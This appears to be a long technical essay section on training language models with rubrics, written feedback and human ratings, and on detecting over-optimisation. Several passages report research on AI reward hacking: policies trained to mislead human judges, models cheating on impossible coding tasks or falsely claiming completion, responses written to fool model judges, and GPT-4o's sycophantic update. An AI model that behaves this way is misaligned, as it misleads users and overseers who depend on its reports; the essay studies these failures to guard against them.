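The single grade worked better overall than the sum. Compared with a judge that graded answers without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

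A second experiment shows where the medical gain came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. In every case the judge gave one grade, but it had different information:

| What the judge saw besides the conversation | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
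| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

About two-thirds of the 12-point gain came from giving the judge a reference answer. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. A rubric written without a reference answer was hardly better than the reference answer alone, so the expert knowledge behind a rubric seems to matter at least as much as its format.

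The importance labels didn't help. A policy trained with all the criteria and their labels scored 37.2%, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Training with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. In the other experiment, a policy trained on what looks like nearly the same complete rubric scored 35.9%, so gaps of one or two points may be chance.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the sum did worse because fixed weights are brittle. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. In the summed version, meeting a pitfall criterion adds to the reward, so the criterion has to describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. But the pitfall in the paper's medical example is "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that applied this literally would reward an answer for omitting a safety warning. A judge that grades the whole answer is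 more likely to apply the criterion as intended.

These results don't show that people would prefer the answers. GPT-4o mini graded answers both during training and in the medical test, so a policy could have improved its score by learning what that model tends to rate highly. HealthBench also scores answers against criteria, which may favour policies trained on criteria. The multiple-choice test has neither problem, and the gain there was smaller.

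### Criteria that override the rest

Adding up rubric scores lets good qualities make up for a fatal flaw. In the same medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the condition too quickly is dangerous. An answer could recommend all 780 units and still earn 2.0 of the 5.3 available points, or 38% of the full reward, by applying the formula, using the patient's data and describing the condition as severe.

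One solution is to make some criteria essential and give no reward if the answer fails any of them, as the FrontierCode benchmark does for code. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used such a rule to train a model that answers questions about images. An answer gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two of them. Otherwise, it gets the weighted sum.

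Overrides can remove the reward differences within a group that GRPO learns from. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of meeting every essential criterion. All eight answers in a group will then fail $0.9^8 = 43\%$ of the time. When that happens, they all get a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Summing the criterion scores would still rank the eight answers, but it might only teach the policy to add better sources to wrong answers.

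Yu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by stretching the scores on each criterion within a group. For example, transcriptions with one mistake and ten mistakes might both score above 0.9, and stretching widens the gap between them. If every answer does badly on a criterion but some do worse than others, the best one gets a stretched score of 0.5, which is just high enough to escape the override, so the policy still has something to learn from.

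The researchers compared their method with rewarding only correct final answers, using three sets of training questions and 15 benchmarks. The original model averaged 73.5. Training on final answers raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three sets, and training on rubrics raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. They picked the best saved version of each model using the same 15 benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all of these scores. The two methods also differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the override helped.

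An override suits flaws that make an output useless or dangerous whatever else it contains, such as a misleading account of where the tutoring gains came from. A missing source is not serious enough for an override. For most other important qualities, a large weight is enough. In the four-criterion example, any weight above 5 for correctness ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and wrong answers can still get different scores.

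### A rubric from a hundred expert verdicts

A developer can also start from overall verdicts and work back to the criteria. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard for a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. The method has four steps:

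1. Experts look at about 100 questions with their rewritten queries. They grade each query 0, 1 or 2 for whether the documents it found answer the question, and explain why.
2. The researchers turn the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the meaning of the question and the names in it. The experts' priorities set the weights, which range from 0.15 to 0.35.
3. A model judge applies the rubric, and the researchers check its scores against expert grades that they held back.
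4. Training uses a weighted average of the rubric score and an automatic score for the search results.

The third step is the most important to copy. If a rubric can't reproduce the verdicts it came from, a policy trained on it will probably learn the wrong thing.

The researchers tested the method on 9,000 questions. They also measured how often the queries in a group of eight got different rewards before training, since GRPO can't learn from a group without differences:

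| Reward | Answer in the top three documents | Groups with different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original question) | 71.9% | – |
| Hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% | 43.9% to 44.6% |

The graded search score gave the policy far more to learn from, but the results were no better than searching with the original question. Adding the rubric improved the results. The rubric made up between 15% and 45% of the reward in the three versions that used it, and the exact share made little difference.

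The paper reports an improvement of up to 6 percentage points over hit-or-miss training, but that training made the search worse. The gain over unchanged questions was 2.1 points, about three times the standard error. The test used public questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the method works when no answer key exists. The researchers also didn't try a rubric that a model wrote without experts, so the experts' contribution is uncertain.

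### Learning from comments without a score

All of these methods eventually reduce the feedback to a number. The comments "accurate but hard to follow" and "easy to follow but vague" might both become a 6 out of 10, although they call for opposite changes. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) arrange training methods by how much of the original feedback they keep, from full written critiques to single scores.

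Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model to write the kind of answer that would receive a given comment. They call it a feedback-conditional policy. Users can then ask for an answer that deserves a favourable comment. In the ideal case, the probability of output $o$ for request $x$ and comment $c$ is

$$P(o \mid x, c) \propto P_0(o \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, o)$$

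Here $P_0$ is the original model's probability of writing the output, and the last term is the probability that the output would receive the comment.

Suppose 10% of a model's tutoring summaries mention the three schools. Raters write "explains where the gains came from" about 80% of those summaries and 5% of the others. If the developer asks for a summary that deserves this comment, the share that mention the schools rises to

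$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 64\%$$

But suppose raters write "clear and convincing" about 30% of the summaries that mention the schools and 60% of those that don't. Asking for summaries with that comment then lowers the share that mention the schools to about 5%. Written comments can therefore pass on raters' systematic errors just as scores do.

In the first of two training stages, the original model writes eight answers to each problem, and the researchers keep one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, comments on both. The policy then learns to produce each answer when given the problem and the comment.

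In the second stage, the researchers put a favourable comment in front of each problem, and the policy generates an answer to match it. GPT-5-nano then writes a new comment on the answer, and the policy trains on the answer paired with this new comment instead of the original one. If an answer meant to be "correct and clear" is wrong, the policy learns to associate it with criticism.

Luo and colleagues compared this with methods that use scores, starting from the same small model:

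| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO with scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Comments worked about as well as the best methods that use scores. The policy also learned how the comments relate to the quality of an answer. On one mathematics benchmark, it got 68.5% of the problems right when the researchers asked for answers deserving praise, and 17.1% when they asked for answers deserving harsh criticism.

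The title overstates what the experiment showed, because the researchers used correctness to choose the answers for the first stage and scores to choose the favourable comments. The tasks were also all clear-cut. A score already conveys most of what matters on a mathematics problem, so the method may help more with essays, which the researchers did not test. The comments also came from a model. When GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers, accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.3% to 32.8% in a smaller training setup.

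### Turning comments into advice

A comment on one summary is of limited use for writing the next one unless it is turned into general advice. For example, "you left out the three schools" could become "say whether a few cases account for most of an average effect", which also helps with summarizing a paper about school meals. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) train policies on general advice of this kind.

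The policy first writes an answer. A second model, the coach, compares the answer with a rubric and writes advice that would also apply to similar requests. A third model, the teacher, sees this advice before the request. The teacher is normally a frozen copy of the original policy, so the advice is the main thing it has that the policy lacks. Training then makes the policy's choice of each word more like the teacher's by minimising

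$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the request, $e$ is the advice, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $|y|$ is its length. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next word are from the teacher's. For example, if the policy has written "average scores rose", the advice makes the teacher more likely to continue with "mainly because of three schools", and training makes the policy more likely to do the same. After training, the policy no longer needs the coach or the advice.

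Ye and colleagues trained two small models on 7,500 real user requests, with either GPT-4o or a copy of the policy as the coach. They compared this with GRPO, for which the coach model gave a single grade from 1 to 10 while shown the rubric. Across five benchmarks and four pairings of policy and coach, coaching beat GRPO in 18 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. For example, when an 8-billion-parameter model coached itself, its win rate against a reference model on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 40.0%, compared with 37.3% after GRPO and 34.5% before training.

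In that setting, coaching raised scores less than GRPO did on the training requests but more on new ones. This suggests that the policy trained on grades had partly learned to get higher grades without giving better answers. But GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers, and the reported scores are averages over the three best saved versions of each policy. Ye and colleagues say that a stronger judge gave consistent results.

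A smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, varied what the teacher saw:

| Training | Score on user requests | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0% |
| GRPO with grades | 67.7 | 67.6% |
| Teacher sees one of ten stock suggestions | 66.3 | 68.5% |
| Teacher sees the full critique | 67.9 | 64.6% |
| Teacher sees only the rubric | 68.1 | 65.6% |
| Teacher sees general advice | 68.6 | 68.8% |

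Showing the teacher only the rubric gained 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 with advice, so most of the improvement on user requests didn't depend on comments about the policy's own answers. The advice did help preserve other skills. Ye and colleagues think that critiques and rubrics make the teacher write more like a critic, and that the policy copies this.

They also argue that text can carry far more information than a score. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of advice could in theory carry about 17,600 bits. They acknowledge that the useful amount is much smaller, as the good result from showing only the rubric also suggests.

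Neither study used comments from people. A model that gives itself feedback may also miss its own mistakes. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. If neither model checks whether a few schools account for an average, a longer comment won't help.

### What the rubric leaves out

A rubric can't directly reward a quality that nobody wrote down. Gunjal and colleagues found that using the same general criteria for every question, such as concision and correct information, worked worse than using rubrics written for each question. A general rubric for summaries would probably include accuracy and clarity, and the misleading tutoring summary could meet both. Only someone who had studied the results would think to add the criterion "says that three schools account for most of the gain".

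Overall verdicts can help find such gaps. If two summaries get the same rubric score but the statistician firmly prefers one, the rubric is missing something that matters to her. The developer can ask her for a reason and turn it into a criterion. Some reasons will be hard to put into words, so it may be worth basing part of the reward on a reward model trained on overall verdicts. But that brings back the reward model's biases, such as scoring longer summaries higher, so its share should be small.

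Experts are expensive, and having them write every rubric would often be impractical. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues contain about 155,000 criteria, which would take nearly 2,600 hours to write at one minute each. Rubrics that models wrote from reference answers worked about as well as rubrics that people wrote, so experts could supply the answers and leave most of the writing to a model. For one narrow task, grading 100 examples may be enough, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

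### Policies that learn the wording

A policy can also satisfy a criterion without doing what the criterion's author wanted. If the criterion is "mentions differences between schools", the policy can add "results varied between schools" to every summary. A criterion that requires the summary to state how much of the gain came from the three schools is harder to meet with a stock phrase.

Comments can have the same problem. In Luo and colleagues' second training stage, praise for concise answers led the policy to write shorter and shorter ones, and training became unstable. Removing comments about length solved this. A developer who wants short summaries can set a word limit instead.

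Judges also give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that applied individual criteria correctly 95.0% of the time. Their rubrics had about three criteria each, and the judge got all of them right for 87.3% of answers. If errors were independent, the same judge would get all the criteria in a ten-criterion rubric right for only about 60% of answers ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Detailed rubrics therefore need very reliable judges, unless the errors mostly cancel out.

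To reduce undeserved credit, Yu and colleagues use a program to check each criterion that has a definite answer, such as a number or a time. A language model copies the value from the policy's answer, and the program compares it with the correct one. They don't show the language model the correct value, because it might copy that instead. For the remaining criteria, they give the judge a written reference but not the image, so that it can't work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it.

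They tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, 250 of each type. The table shows how often the judge gave undeserved credit:

| Type of response | All precautions | Judge sees everything | No checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning but no final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

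The differences are modest but all in the same direction. Accuracy on ordinary responses was between 94.6% and 95.3% in all three setups, so testing on those alone wouldn't have revealed the weakness. Even with every precaution, the judge often gave credit to responses written to fool it, and a policy in training has many chances to discover what fools the judge.

For the tutoring summary, a program could check the number of schools and the average gain, and the judge could check whether the summary explains the connection between them. Before training, the developer should write some bad summaries, including one that contains every phrase in the rubric but draws the wrong conclusion, and see what scores they get.

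### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can work at first and fail later in training because the policy changes. Chen, Han and colleagues describe building rubrics from past failures or from differences between candidate outputs, both of which can supply new criteria as training continues. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Rezaei and colleagues, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which draws new criteria from comparisons between outputs. Gunjal and colleagues suggest changing the criteria's weights instead, so that training focuses on correctness first and style later.

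A developer could combine these ideas with overall verdicts by asking the statistician every few days to compare 20 summaries from the current policy with 20 from an earlier one. She wouldn't see the rubric or know which policy produced which set. If the current summaries have higher rubric scores but she prefers the earlier ones, the rubric is rewarding something she doesn't value. The developer can then use her reasons to add new criteria or clarify old ones. A flaw that affects 10% of the current summaries has an 88% chance of appearing at least once among the 20, and that chance rises if training makes the flaw more common.

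The developer should test each revision of the rubric on expert verdicts that were not used to write it, because a criterion that corrects one summary's score may lower the scores of good summaries. The developer should also rescore a fixed set of old summaries with the new rubric. Otherwise, a rise in the average score could mean that the summaries have improved or only that the new rubric is easier to satisfy.

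## Detecting when training has exploited the raters

An output can get a high rating because it is good or because raters overrate it. Training rewards both, whether the feedback is a thumbs up, a grade or a rubric score. So when a policy's ratings rise, its outputs may have improved, or it may have learned what raters overrate. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after higher predicted ratings have stopped corresponding to better outputs.

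### Why selection favours errors

Suppose a summary's rating equals its true quality plus an error. The two are independent and normally distributed, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A policy writes 16 summaries and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. The ratings have a variance of 2, and the largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected rating of the chosen summary is

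$$1.77 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.50$$

Quality accounts for half of the variance in ratings and error for the other half, so the summary's expected quality is only 1.25. If the developer picks from 1,000 summaries, the expected rating is 4.58 and the expected quality is 2.29. The rating overstates quality by more, but the chosen summary still has higher expected quality than the one picked from 16.

More raters also help. Averaging four independent ratings reduces the error variance to 0.25 and raises the expected quality of the best of 16 outputs to 1.58, compared with 1.77 for perfect ratings.

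Systematic error is worse, because choosing from more summaries can lower quality and extra raters don't help. Suppose 10% of the policy's summaries of the tutoring trial leave out the three schools, and all raters like those best because they read more smoothly. The top-rated summary will leave out the schools whenever at least one of the 16 does, which happens $1 - 0.9^{16} = 81\%$ of the time. With 64 summaries, it happens 99.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar but more gradual effect, because it makes highly rated kinds of summary more common.

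The reward model adds errors of its own. Suppose the summaries in its training data cite between two and six figures, and each extra figure makes a summary 0.5 points better. The reward model learns to add 0.5 points per figure, and the policy starts citing 14. The reward model scores these summaries 6 points above a summary with two figures. But if every figure after the sixth makes a summary 0.5 points worse, they should score 2 points below it. Raters would notice this problem as soon as they saw the new summaries, but they would still miss the three schools. The developer therefore needs to know whether the policy is exploiting the reward model or the raters.

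### When the policy exploits the reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, because measuring over-optimisation with people would take a huge number of ratings. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the gold model.

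The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, which measures how far training has moved the policy. When the researchers picked the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and when they used reinforcement learning, it followed $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and is back to 0 when $d = 4$. The KL divergence from picking the best of $n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

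Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped a lot, while training four times on the same ones didn't help. A penalty for moving away from the original policy worked like stopping training early. It gave no better gold score at the same distance from that policy, though this could depend on the experiment's settings.

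The models in this experiment are now very old, but later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

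But quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting outputs by its scores does no harm. It also cites a 2025 study by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then improve. A developer therefore has to measure how quality changes in each project.

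Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

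This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12%, and that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The theory behind it gives an upper limit on how much a policy can gain, but doesn't predict how fast quality falls after that.

All of these experiments treat a model's scores or verdicts as the truth, so they measure what happens when a policy exploits the gap between a reward model and its raters, but not what happens when the raters are wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

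### When the policy exploits people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and programming problems with automated tests. Both have known answers, so the researchers could count how often people misjudged an answer.

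They trained two policies on the questions. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar questions, and the other from choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code. New judges then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program:

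| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although correctness hardly changed. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training.

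Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the judges earned more for correct verdicts and spent about as long on each output as before. The reward signal seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policy answered correctly more often, and its wrong answers misled judges far less often.

The time limit probably mattered a lot. A passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The judges had three minutes. The study didn't test whether more time would have helped, and it used models with only seven billion parameters, so its percentages don't apply to current systems.

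Newer models also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily, so these figures don't measure how often people are fooled.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A policy can also exploit its raters in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

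According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

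A small change in the reward weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer 1 point less than an honest one, and the thumbs reward gives it 1.5 points more. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 30%, the flattering answer scores $0.7 - 0.45 = 0.25$ points lower overall. At 50%, it scores $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$ points higher, and training favours it. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, or an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

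Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. Users who enjoy flattery will also approve of it in a trial, so the trial shared a bias with the reward it was supposed to check. The update also did well on the automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

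In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users later regret, but not with advice whose harm they never notice. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, and would block a release over behaviour problems even if user trials looked good.

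### Whether human approval can ever be enough

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval can't be enough for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Their main concern is AI agents that research whether the next, more capable AI system is safe to release. If people are systematically wrong about such research, their approval doesn't show that it is correct. Training for approval then removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they are least likely to notice. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but training optimises AI agents for it more strongly. Agents may also make different mistakes from people, and can produce far more work than people have time to review.

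Combining results is another problem. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they instead all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is about 20%. A reviewer could check every paper carefully without realising that they share the assumption. In most fields, later work would expose the mistake, but here that might happen only after somebody has released a dangerous system.

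In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is more optimistic, despite his team's slow progress on hard fuzzy tasks. He thinks people only need to build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as they are, which could then work on the harder problem of aligning more capable systems. People can still understand research at their own level in their own field. If the AI researcher is bad at choosing promising ideas, it can try many and repeat the most interesting experiments. Leike also cites automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Anthropic's models did much better on these in November 2025 than in May.

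Leike's case has weaknesses. He calls the audits very imperfect, and they depend on a model judge. Repeating an experiment can expose a lucky result, but not a mistaken interpretation that every repeat shares. One reader of his post objected that judgement calls occur throughout research, even in choosing what to plot, so nobody could check them all separately.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument has gaps too. They explain how serious errors could escape review but don't estimate how often this would happen. A research team that can spend weeks repeating the analysis should also catch many more errors than someone with three minutes.

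The disagreement depends largely on how often careful reviewers miss serious errors, which researchers can measure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research questions that people answered only after the agents' training data end. Reviewers who haven't seen the answers could then judge the agents' work. Until someone has done this on a reasonable scale, it seems unwise to treat reviewers' approval as proof that work is correct on tasks where a mistake would do serious harm.

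### Slow review during training

For less dangerous work, such as the tutoring summaries, a developer can compare quick ratings with slower, better judgements. Before training starts, the developer should set aside some research papers and never train on summaries of them. The education statistician then compares the original policy's summaries of these papers with those by each new version, using the same kind of blind comparison as for checking a rubric. She should read the papers and take as long as she needs.

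Suppose she compares 50 pairs for each version, and the developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn predicted ratings into expected win rates:

| Version | Predicted rating above the original | Expected win rate | Statistician prefers the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% | 66% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% | 64% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88% | 50% |

The widening gap between the last two columns is a warning, but it is not enough reason to stop, because random error also makes predicted ratings too high even while quality is still improving. The fall from 66% to 50% is more worrying. Each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, though, and the fall could still be chance, so the statistician should compare version 4 directly with version 2.

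The developer should write down a stopping rule before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to explain away an expert's doubts when every other number looks good, much as OpenAI did. One possible rule is to stop training unless the expert prefers the new version to the best earlier version in at least 25 of 50 comparisons. A new version she would prefer 60% of the time in the long run fails this test about 6% of the time, and one she would prefer 40% of the time fails about 90% of the time. After a failure, it makes sense to pause and review another 50 pairs before abandoning the new version.

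Choosing a version by its audit result can exploit the audit too. If eight versions are all as good as the original, the one with the best result will win about 60% of its 50 comparisons on average, just by luck. The developer should therefore confirm the final choice on papers that played no part in the choice.

Even in a slow review, the statistician can't detect an error that her whole profession makes, and she will miss many rare flaws. If 1% of summaries have a serious flaw, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including at least one of them. KL divergence doesn't solve this, because it measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the change is good or bad.

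### Fresh ratings

When the statistician finds a problem, the developer should also collect quick ratings of the current summaries from ordinary raters. Together, the two kinds of judgement help to identify the cause:

| Predicted rating | Fresh quick ratings | Slow expert review | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Rises | Real improvement | Continue |
| Rises | Fall | Falls | Policy exploits the reward model | Retrain the reward model on the fresh ratings |
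| Rises | Rise | Falls | Policy exploits the raters | Change the raters, their time or the question |

In the third case, retraining on fresh ratings would make the problem worse, because the new reward model would learn the raters' mistake from more examples. If quick ratings fall while expert review improves, the experts may value something that ordinary readers don't, and the developer has to decide whose judgement matters.

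Fresh ratings are also worth collecting before anything goes wrong. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula for reinforcement learning that splitting the same amount of training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about $0.69\beta d$, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeats this conclusion, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and their calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

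### Delayed outcomes

Outcomes after people use an output can reveal errors that both raters and experts missed. For the tutoring summary, the most direct outcome is whether the board's own programme raises scores, but that takes years and depends on much besides the summary. A quicker measure is to ask board members a week after they read the summary whether most of the schools in the trial gained. If 50% answer correctly after reading one version's summaries and 70% after reading another's, the developer needs about 125 members per version to detect the difference, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

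Such a quiz tests only the facts that somebody thought to ask about. More direct outcomes can also be riskier to collect. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin gives the example of training an AI system to make money. Trading with real money is more informative than trading with virtual money, but the system can lose real money.

### Giving raters AI help

If raters make mistakes because they lack time or knowledge, an AI assistant might help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. High-quality raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI system searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was measured as the share of its verdicts that agreed.

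The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers and 80.6% for the majority vote of several workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers were right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave workers different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts didn't help.

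Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority verdicts from workers who saw the evidence. Seeing the evidence may not account for all of the extra two points, because some of these workers had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised workers without help reached 82.7% individually, and combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate.

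Sending people only the uncertain cases also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. Figures from Jain and colleagues imply that the AI misjudged 236 sentences, and that people never saw about 125 of them. A policy trained on the combined verdicts could learn to make exactly that kind of mistake. Jain and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their study doesn't show how reliable the method would be during training. A developer who uses it should also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

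For the tutoring summary, a sensible assistant would show raters the table of results for each school, with the relevant passages from the paper, and leave the verdict to them. That could help an ordinary rater notice the three missing schools. The developer should retest the assistant every few months, because the best kind of help may change as raters improve.

Factual claims are fairly easy to judge once someone has found the evidence, but helping people judge whole research projects is harder. Bowkis and colleagues discuss splitting a difficult question into smaller ones, which helps if the smaller ones are easier to answer. Some of them will still require judgement, though, and somebody has to combine the answers without counting the same evidence twice.

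### Training on easier tasks

Another approach is to train a model on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill transfers to tasks they can't. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might learn to design better ones. But confirming that the skill transferred requires judging performance on the hard task, and if people could do that reliably, they could train the model on that task directly.

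They report no experiment in which this worked on a hard-to-supervise task, and they doubt that ordinary training on checkable tasks will be enough. Models write well, but this may not be due to transfer from checkable tasks, because people can give reliable feedback on writing. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were better at running experiments than at interpreting them, which also suggests that one skill doesn't guarantee the other.

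Researchers can measure transfer on tasks with known answers. In work on weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 75% accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels but would reach 80% with correct ones. The model has then recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 75%. Leike counts this among the areas where progress is measurable. But the calculation requires correct labels, so researchers can't do it for tasks that people can't judge.

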